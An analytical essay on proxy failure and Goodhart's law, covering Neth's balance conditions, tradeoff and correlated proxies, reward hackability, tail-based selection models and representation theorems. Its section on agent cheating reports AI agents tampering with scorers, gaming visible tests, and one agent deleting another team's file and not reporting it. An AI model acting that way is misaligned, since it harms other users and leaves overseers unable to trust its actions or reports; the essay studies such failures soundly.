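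Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If no state is worth less than 0, then the states worth at least 0 are all the states within the cost limit, which extend downwards forever. He replaces *x* + *y* in the running example with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and maximising *x* still leads to (4.25, 0), which is worse than (3, 3), but Compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer bounded utility functions, since unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

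I think this objection counts against Compactness as a general explanation of proxy failure, but not against the theorem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm can be arbitrarily large, which is possible only if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

Maximising a bounded utility function can also cause severe harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but scores the crash at 1, maximising it makes the trains collide because of that single error. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

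### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state where true utility is highest, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising a subset proxy leaves every unmentioned feature at its lower bound, so it can't lead to the best state when Minimal Balance holds. The running example satisfies Minimal Balance because *y* is 3.32 in the best state and 0 at the end point.

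Minimal Balance can fail even when people care about the features the proxy leaves out. In an example of Neth's, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below 0, and the proxy leaves out *x*. People want *x*, but it uses up eight times as much of the limit as the same level of *y*. True utility is highest, at about 7.17, when *x* is 0 and *y* is about 3.58, and maximising *y* alone produces the same state. So whether Minimal Balance holds depends on how much of the limit each feature uses up as well as on how much people value it.

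Neth supports the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed set of resources. He suggests that a good settlement would give something to at least some of the people absent from the negotiations. The comparison is only suggestive, because features have no claim to a fair share. When a feature takes as many resources to increase as *x* does here, giving it nothing is the right decision.

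Falling short of the best possible state may not be much of a problem anyway. Someone who starts at (2, 2) and maximises *x* ends up better off, even though Minimal Balance holds. Neth therefore introduces a stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, which has two parts:

- some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound in the starting state
- the starting state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound

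Maximising the proxy leaves that feature at its lower bound, so the final state must be worse than the initial one.

The best feasible state without any *y* is (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, and fails at (2, 2), which is worth 4. For the department, Actual Balance holds if its current research is better than anything it could achieve by publishing only papers of no significance.

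Both conditions require less of the utility function than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank. Actual Balance therefore gives the same result whether true utility is *x* + *y* or the bounded version. The ranking can even leave some states incomparable, as long as the starting state is comparable with those it must rank above.

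### How much a proxy costs

Neth also defines two measures of how much someone loses by maximising a proxy. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the end point. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the end point. The two starting states compare as follows:

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
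| True utility at the end | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Compactness | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss matters to someone who could work out their true utility function but would lose some utility in doing so. Neth points out that working it out and maximising it is better than maximising the proxy as long as the utility lost is no more than the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.40 here.

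That is the right comparison only if the alternative is to maximise the proxy all the way. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and stops as soon as the spare units run out reaches a true utility of 6.58, only 0.06 below the best possible. Knowing the true utility function would then be worth very little to them, provided they knew to stop at that point.

### How much Actual Balance assumes

By the theorem, maximising a proxy leads to a state where the features it leaves out are at their lower bounds. Such a state is worse than the present one by the assumption of Actual Balance, so maximising the proxy lowers true utility.

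Economists made a similar assumption long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why homeowners so rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, when delays are common and disruptive. In their model, a builder divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided, so any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all the effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention, so a fixed wage is best. They use this assumption to model the idea that the unmeasured part is "very important".

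Marklund and colleagues similarly assume that the status quo is far better than what a capable system would produce by maximising an arbitrary objective. They support this assumption with examples but don't derive it.

An assumption like this is still useful if people can check it without knowing their whole utility function. Most departments could say whether they would give up their present research for any number of worthless papers. However, people can easily answer a different question by mistake. Someone at (2, 2) might imagine their present situation without any *y*, which is (2, 0), and conclude that losing *y* would be terrible, since true utility would fall from 4 to 2. But Actual Balance requires a comparison with the best anyone could do without *y*, which is worth 4.25. The two comparisons differ so much because (2, 2) uses only 8 of the 20 units, leaving a lot of *x* to gain.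 People with many unused resources are therefore the most likely to think that Actual Balance holds when it doesn't.

Neth could also have used a weaker assumption than Actual Balance. Suppose a town could cope with losing either of its two bridges but not both. If the bridges are the only unmentioned features, Actual Balance may fail, because it requires a single feature whose loss would be bad enough. But maximising the proxy drives *all* unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so the town would lose both bridges. The argument only needs the starting state to be better than every feasible state in which all the unmentioned features are at their lower bounds.

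### Features that do not compete for resources

The minimisation theorem depends on the assumption that cost rises with every feature. If lowering a feature that the proxy leaves out frees no resources for raising the proxy, there is no reason to expect maximising the proxy to lower that feature.

Some features may even support one another. Suppose that, in the running example, nobody can have *x* without at least half as much *y*, perhaps because people can't stay happy in very ugly surroundings. The highest possible *x* is then 4, with *y* at 2. Someone who starts at (3, 3) and maximises *x* still has a true utility of 6, and someone who starts at (2, 2) gains 2. The proof of the theorem fails here because nobody at (4, 2) can lower *y* without also lowering *x*.

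Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how such connections affect the use of a measure. A school wants teachers to teach both basic skills, which it can test, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. If teachers do some of both, the best rate of reward for test results is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₂ measures how quickly further effort on one becomes more burdensome for the teacher as effort on the other increases, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly further effort on each becomes more burdensome as effort on that same skill increases. *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the test.

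Suppose the test has no noise, so that the denominator is 1, and B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If they compete, with C₁₂ at 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If they support each other, with C₁₂ at −0.5, it is 1.5. If they compete, with C₁₂ again at 0.5, and higher-order thinking is three times as valuable, so that B₂ is 3, the best rate is −0.5. The school would then do better to penalise good test results than to reward them.

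How often features compete is an empirical question. Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already applied the economists' result to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They argue that designers often think of a job as one task when it is several. Someone who asks a robot to fetch coffee also wants it not to hurt anyone in the break room, and a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee may do worse at avoiding harm. Time and computing power are limited, so some competition between tasks seems hard to avoid.

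Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell from a similar model. In their model, an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities, and an evaluation covers only some of them. The evaluation accounts for a share λ of what drives the system's behaviour, and the designer's real aims account for the rest. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation leaves out, though sometimes it still puts in some. The loss shrinks but doesn't disappear when one kind of effort improves several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

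Their idea also applies to the running example. If λ is 0.5, the system in effect maximises *x* + 0.5*y*. It ends at about (3.74, 2.74), worth 6.47, which is better than (3, 3). If λ is 0.9, it ends at about (4.18, 0.86), worth 5.05, which is worse. The system does as well as (3, 3) when λ is 0.75. Wang and Huang's theorem compares the outcome with the best possible one, so like Minimal Balance it leaves open whether people end up worse off than they started. An objective such as *x* + 0.5*y* includes every feature but trades them off at the wrong rate, so it is a tradeoff proxy and falls outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

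### The end point and the route

Even when features compete and Actual Balance holds, the theorem settles only where maximising the proxy ends. In the running example, very different routes lead to (4.25, 0):

| Start | Route | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Spend the spare units on *x*, then trade *y* for *x* | Rises from 6 to 6.58, then falls to 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | Go in a straight line | Falls steadily from 6 to 4.25 |
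| (3, 3) | Drop *y* to 0 almost at once, then raise *x* | Falls from 6 to about 3, then rises to 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | Spend the spare units on *x*, then trade *y* for *x* | Rises from 4 to 6, then falls to 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | Go in a straight line | Rises steadily from 4 to 4.25 |

On the first route, true utility stays above its starting level until *x* reaches 4, which is 80% of the way from 3 to 4.25, and nearly all the harm comes in the last fifth. On the route that drops *y* at once, true utility is lowest near the beginning, and continuing to maximise the proxy recovers some of the loss. That route is wasteful, but the model allows it because the proxy never falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that behaves like this, destroying a large amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and conclude that the only safe response is to switch it off immediately.

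The routes from (2, 2) also show that "proxy failure" is ambiguous. Someone who spends the spare units first ends with true utility 0.25 above where it started but 1.75 below the peak of 6 it reached along the way. This looks like proxy failure because true utility eventually fell, although Actual Balance doesn't hold. Someone who goes in a straight line reaches the same end point without true utility ever falling. Actual Balance rules out ending below the start, but a person who had reached 6 would have good reason to regret going on.

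Whether optimising a proxy helps at first also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small model of a system that chooses among a handful of outputs. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces. As optimisation pressure increases, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. The fall comes late because it takes a lot of pressure to make such rare outputs common. Another proxy makes its largest error on an output that the system already produces often, and optimising for it lowers true reward from the start.

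## Other kinds of proxy and what has been observed

The theorem that maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum applies only to proxies that omit something. A department could instead score both papers and originality but give papers too much weight. It could also score something it doesn't value at all, such as grant applications, because good research tends to follow from them. These proxies can fail too, but for different reasons and often less badly.

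### Wrong exchange rates

A *tradeoff proxy* includes every relevant feature but trades them off at the wrong rates. In the running example, where true utility is *x* + *y*, someone who maximises 4*x* + *y* ends at (4, 2), which has a true utility of 6. This is 0.64 less than the best feasible state provides, whereas someone who leaves *y* out ends up 2.40 below that best state.

The loss is smaller because the trading stops sooner. At (4, 2), a small gain in *x* costs four times as much *y*, which is the proxy's own exchange rate, so further trades no longer raise the proxy. With a weight of *w* on *x*, the loss is log₂((*w* + 1)²/4*w*) for any *w* from 1 to 19:

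| Weight on *x* | Final state | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6 | 0.64 |
| 10 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 19 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Getting a weight wrong by a factor of two does very little harm, but a weight of 19 leads to the same final state as a proxy that ignores *y*. Errors that large are easy to make when features have no common unit. For example, a department that adds its paper count to an originality grade out of five has given one paper the same weight as one grade point, probably without thinking about it.

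Cross and colleagues prove how bad a tradeoff proxy can be. The efficient frontier is the set of feasible states where raising one feature requires lowering another. If the features are bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some function rises with every feature and is highest at exactly that state. Maximising a tradeoff proxy can therefore bring true utility down to its lowest value on the frontier, but no further. In the running example that value is 4.25, so someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4, gains from maximising any tradeoff proxy, though someone who starts at (3, 3) may lose.

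Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Its designers have trained it to care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. A function can rise with both features and still be highest where the system serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

As with their railway example, Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. To estimate how likely one is, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which they don't have. They also prove that a proxy can match true utility arbitrarily closely on any share of possible states short of all of them, and still be highest at the worst state. They build this proxy by adding a very thin spike at that state, and they admit that it isn't a natural function.

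The spike works because the proxy is badly wrong in some state. If a proxy is within ε of true utility in *every* feasible state, maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility compared with choosing the best state. The chosen state's true utility is at most ε below its proxy score, and the best state's true utility is at most ε above its own score, which is no higher than the chosen state's. Checking a proxy on typical states doesn't establish this bound, because the large errors may be in unchecked states.

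### When a proxy and true reward can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy of any kind can mislead. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if some change to the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, raises the reward under one function and lowers it under the other.

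In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the designers reward it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy adds at least one clean room and loses at most the kitchen. If the designers reward it only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but has a lower true reward.

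However, the proxy that omits only the kitchen is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. Its expected reward is 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward function. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 but its true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when the system can use any policy, including random ones. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the proof uses random mixtures of the best policy and the worst. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as a mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy and a 60% chance of the worst, but the same proxy reward as a mixture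 with a 60% chance of the best. A mixture with a 50% chance of the best then has more true reward than the third policy and less proxy reward. This can be ruled out only if the two percentages match for every policy, so the functions must rank policies identically. The same problem arises among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because small random variations among them are enough to produce a disagreement.

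With only finitely many policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward function without ranking any two policies in the opposite order. One way to construct such a proxy is to change the true function gradually and stop when two policies tie, before any pair swaps places. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. But the proxy may be hardly any simpler than the true function. In one small environment with four policies that don't randomise, a proxy can tie two of them, but tying three makes all four equal.

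They conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will "invariably be hackable" relative to people's broad values. Designers must therefore either encode the broad values, which may be intractable, or accept the risk of hacking. This dilemma is close to Neth's and applies to tradeoff proxies as well as to proxies that leave features out.

But hackability is a much weaker property than proxy failure. In the running example, 1.01*x* + *y* is hackable relative to *x* + *y*, yet the loss from maximising it is less than 0.0001. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts disagreements that training would never encounter. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if its reward function would score that outcome badly. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies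 by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

Some errors in a proxy can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual method of reinforcement learning for language models, which gradually makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If a model often produces mediocre answers and rarely produces excellent ones, training on the true reward can stall arbitrarily long on the mediocre answers, because they score above average and come up often. A proxy that wrongly gives mediocre answers a low score steers the model towards better answers.

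They also prove that errors about an output have a negligible effect if the output is improbable enough, though it must be more improbable the longer training lasts. Their mathematical model is simple, with a single prompt and exact gradients, but it gives a reason to judge a proxy together with the system that will optimise it.

### Proxies that accompany what people value

A *correlated proxy* scores something that people don't value in itself but usually find together with what they do value. Mistaking a means for an end can produce such a proxy. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream because she wants to be healthy. Her AI assistant might infer that she enjoys vegetables, and then cook more of them instead of looking for a healthier ice cream.

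They give an example in which a slight mistake of this kind produces the worst possible result. A system spends most of its time in an ordinary state worth 0. It occasionally reaches the means, where each step is worth −1. It can then move on to the end, which is worth a lot, before returning to the ordinary state.

Suppose the end has a true reward of 20, each step at the means has a true reward of −1, and the system takes 100 steps on average to reach the means. If it always moves on to the end, it earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Now suppose the proxy gives the means a reward of 1 instead. Under the proxy, moving on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying at the means earns 1 a step. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 a step. Similarly, if a department rewarded grant applications in this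 way, its staff would write applications all year and never do the research.

The result depends on how hard it is to return to the end. If the system needed only 10 steps to reach the means, moving on would earn 1.75 per step under the proxy, and the same mistake would do no harm. Marklund and his co-authors leave a more general theorem to future work, but they prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices makes this mistake when people choose with the future in mind, as Alice did.

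The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial provides a real case of a correlated proxy. Among people who had survived a heart attack, those with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial tested whether this saved lives. The researchers tried the drugs on each patient and kept only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo.

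Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The treatment was supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on a drug died this way, compared with 16 on the placebo.

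Because the researchers assigned patients at random, the difference is strong evidence that the drugs caused the extra deaths. The correlation alone can't explain them, because if extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have neither helped nor harmed patients. The drugs must also have had some harmful effect that counting extra beats didn't measure. In the running example, by contrast, the harm comes from taking resources away from *y*. The trial shows that a plausible proxy can fail badly, but one trial of two drugs isn't enough to estimate how often such proxies fail.

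### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

So far, maximising has meant changing the world, but another model treats it as choosing from a pool of options, such as job applicants. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is true utility and *ξ* is the proxy's error. The decision-maker keeps only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and more optimisation pressure means a higher threshold.

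The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, while very large values stay fairly common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth.

Suppose a department hires whoever has the most citations. If the errors have a light tail, luck alone is unlikely to put anyone at the top, so the person hired is probably good as well as lucky. If the errors have a heavy tail, the person hired is probably someone with an enormous error, such as a minor contributor to one extremely famous paper.

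*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of each claim for errors that are independent of true utility. When the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true utility, the average instead approaches that of the whole pool, so the most extreme selection is no better than choosing at random.

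Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | Among the selected options |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with true utility, which approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but true utility still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average true utility stays below some level short of its maximum |
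| Strong | Average true utility approaches its minimum |

In the benign case, the proxy stops being informative but still helps. This happens when true utility and the error are both normally distributed and true utility varies more. If they are independent and their variances are 3 and 1, raising an already high proxy threshold by one point raises the average true utility of the options above it by about 0.75. But those options all have very similar proxy scores, so the scores are little help in picking the best of them.

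These names are not yet standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the proxy and true utility are negatively correlated among the top scorers. In one of their cases, true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error has a heavy tail. As the threshold rises, average true utility increases, then falls sharply back to 0.5, the average of the whole pool. This is a strong Goodhart's law by their definition but a weak one by the 2025 definition, because choosing at random would do equally well.

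True utility can fall below that of a random choice only if the error depends on true utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which worse options tend to have larger errors. The average true utility of the whole pool is 1. With one choice of settings, the average falls to about 0.14 among options that score above 10 and about 0.003 among those that score above 20, and it approaches 0, the minimum, as scores rise further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if true utility has no minimum, it can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero at every level of true utility. This happens if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. Fraud could produce such a pattern, since a fabricated paper can look very impressive and be worse than no paper.

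Few people have measured these tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's outputs in place of a person. Across 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. Both reward models were small even for 2024, and the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of true utility.

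*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for a better result are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The difficulty of locating it is a real problem. But a lack of proof that errors are harmless is not evidence that they are of the most harmful kind, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are weak evidence that they are not.

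As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if errors are heavy-tailed and the proxy's correlation with true utility is *ρ*, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counter-productive. This threshold is about half the options for a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% for 0.99. The guide can be far too cautious. In one of their own calculations, it gives a limit of one option in 256, but the proxy becomes misleading only when the decision-maker selects fewer than about one in four million.

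### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times. An agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that undermined the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

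In one case, an agent was supposed to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The case closely resembles the subset-proxy model. Free space was the proxy, the other team's work was an unmentioned feature, and the two competed for the same disk.

Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models and reports how often each one cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

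Every model faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come from the models and how their developers trained them. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable public models, so capability alone doesn't make an agent cheat more. Its developers may have trained it on objectives that penalise cheating, which would be a better proxy. The rates also don't measure how much harm each instance did, so they can't be read as losses of true utility. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it harder for a developer to lower a model's score without changing its behaviour more generally.

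The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone could therefore cheat much more often in a team.

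### Predicting with a formula and maximising it

Crude proxies have often predicted surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) compares people's judgements with formulas that put several predictors on a common scale and add them up. In one comparison, 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.60 for the equal-weight formula. In another, an admissions committee's ratings correlated with the faculty's later ratings of the students at 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the formula.

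Nobody chose the equal weights to fit the data, and the formulas left out much that matters about a student. They work partly because good qualities tend to go together, so a formula with the wrong weights or a missing feature still ranks students in much the same order. For example, if two qualities *x* and *y* have equal variance across students and a correlation of 0.5, then *x* + *y* has a correlation of 0.94 with 4*x* + *y* and 0.87 with *x* alone.

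On the efficient frontier the relationship is reversed, because more *x* means less *y*. As someone moves along it from (3.32, 3.32) to (4, 2), 4*x* + *y* rises throughout while *x* + *y* falls. A person making predictions doesn't choose the cases, most of which are far from the frontier, but someone who maximises the same formula moves towards the frontier, where the weights matter most.

A measure can also correlate strongly with true utility across ordinary cases and still give its highest score to a very bad option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content, and scored them with a measure that underestimated how easily people become addicted to what they have already seen. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true utility, but the version with the highest score had a true utility of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

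Predicting an outcome also doesn't change its causes. Extra heartbeats did predict death after a heart attack, and would have kept doing so if doctors had done nothing but count them. Similarly, we may learn a lot from the test scores of applicants who have never heard of the formula, but much less from the scores of those who have spent a year practising for it.

A formula can still be useful after this kind of decline. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes proxy failure as often partial, and an admissions committee selecting from a few hundred applicants applies little optimisation pressure. The committee could reasonably trust an equal-weight formula this year, then check each year whether high scorers still do well once applicants know what the formula rewards.

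## Following the axioms without writing a function

Neth's dilemma starts from the premise that anyone applying decision theory to a real problem needs a utility function to maximise. Many decision theorists would reject this premise. In their view, a person starts with preferences, such as preferring one job candidate to another, and only has to keep them consistent with a few axioms. Someone who does this is maximising a utility function, which Neth says they get "for free", even if nobody writes it down.

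### What the theorems prove

This reply relies on representation theorems, which are proofs that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave one of the first in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known chances, and it has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or likes them equally.
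- **Transitivity:** Someone who likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- **Continuity:** If *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, the person likes some gamble between *A* and *C* exactly as much as *B*.
- **Independence:** Mixing the same chance of the same third prize into two lotteries doesn't change which one the person prefers.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the person prefers. Only the function's unit and zero point are arbitrary.

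An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how this works. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She likes a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as much as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. Suppose she must choose between an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and a 40% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. Independence lets her replace Bangkok with the lottery she likes equally. The even chance then amounts to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, so she must prefer the 40% chance.

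An observer could reach the same answer by giving Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, since the expected utilities are 0.375 and 0.4. The traveller never used these numbers, but she chose as if she had.

In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a theorem that doesn't need known chances. His axioms apply to preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather, Savage infers that they think rain is more likely. With enough such preferences, he can work out the person's probabilities and utilities. His counterpart to Independence is the sure-thing principle, by which a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on states where both lead to the same outcome.

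Savage meant his theory for simplified "small worlds", but it still requires a very large set of acts. Four states and ten outcomes give 10,000 acts, and the person must be able to compare any two of them. Some acts in the set are impossible to perform, such as Thoma's example of one that brings someone great happiness even if the apocalypse happens tomorrow.

### Coherent preferences with bad aims

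Neth replies that obeying the axioms guarantees only that someone maximises *some* function. In the running example, where true utility is *x* + *y*, a person who ranks lotteries by their expected *x* obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but ends up at (4.25, 0). Someone who wants as little of both features as possible also obeys them, and ends up at (0, 0). Neth adds that an AI system could satisfy the axioms and still kill everyone.

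The reply seems stronger than it is because "maximise expected utility" has two meanings, which Buchak distinguishes. It can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", or "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to the second. If people have a true utility function that doesn't depend on their preferences, they can obey the axioms while maximising the expectation of the wrong function.

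The axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many take the certain $2,400 and then the 33% chance of $2,500. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both.

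But someone who makes these choices could say that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just winning nothing. If these are different outcomes, the contradiction disappears. Thoma reports a worry that people could explain away any inconsistency in this way. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. To apply his rule, we have to judge which preferences are reasonable, and we can't work that out from the axioms.

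### People, institutions and machines

Neth's answer is weaker for a person deciding on their own behalf than for a machine. Someone who values *x* and *y* equally, and whose preferences reflect this, already prefers (3, 3) to (4.25, 0). If they have preferences of this kind about every option and obey the axioms, the function they maximise is true utility rather than a proxy, so proxy failure can't happen.

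Few people's preferences are this consistent, however. Suppose a department head prefers an original candidate to a prolific one, the prolific one to a gifted teacher, and the teacher to the original one. Transitivity requires her to change at least one of these preferences but doesn't determine which. If she settles every such conflict by counting papers, she will become perfectly coherent by adopting a narrow utility function.

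Preferences can also drift away from values without becoming inconsistent. Neth discusses what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*, in which simplified metrics replace a person's richer values. Someone who started counting steps for their health may come to care about the count itself, and their preferences could satisfy every axiom before and after the change.

An AI system has no prior values that its preferences could reflect, so its designers have to supply its aims. Neth considers the suggestion that it should obey the axioms and learn *our* preferences, but thinks this is no easier than constructing a proxy. The representation theorems imply that, under suitable assumptions, learning all of someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function.

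Institutions fall somewhere in between. A department's members have values, but the department may not have coherent preferences even if each member does. Suppose one member ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The department needs a further rule for choosing, and a rule that an administrator can apply to hundreds of decisions will probably leave something out.

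### What utility measures

Whether the reply works also depends on what a utility function is. Many economists and philosophers treat it as a convenient summary of a person's preferences. On this view, people have a utility function only if they obey the axioms, and those who obey them have nothing further to maximise. Others think it measures something real, such as how strongly a person desires each outcome or how good each outcome is.

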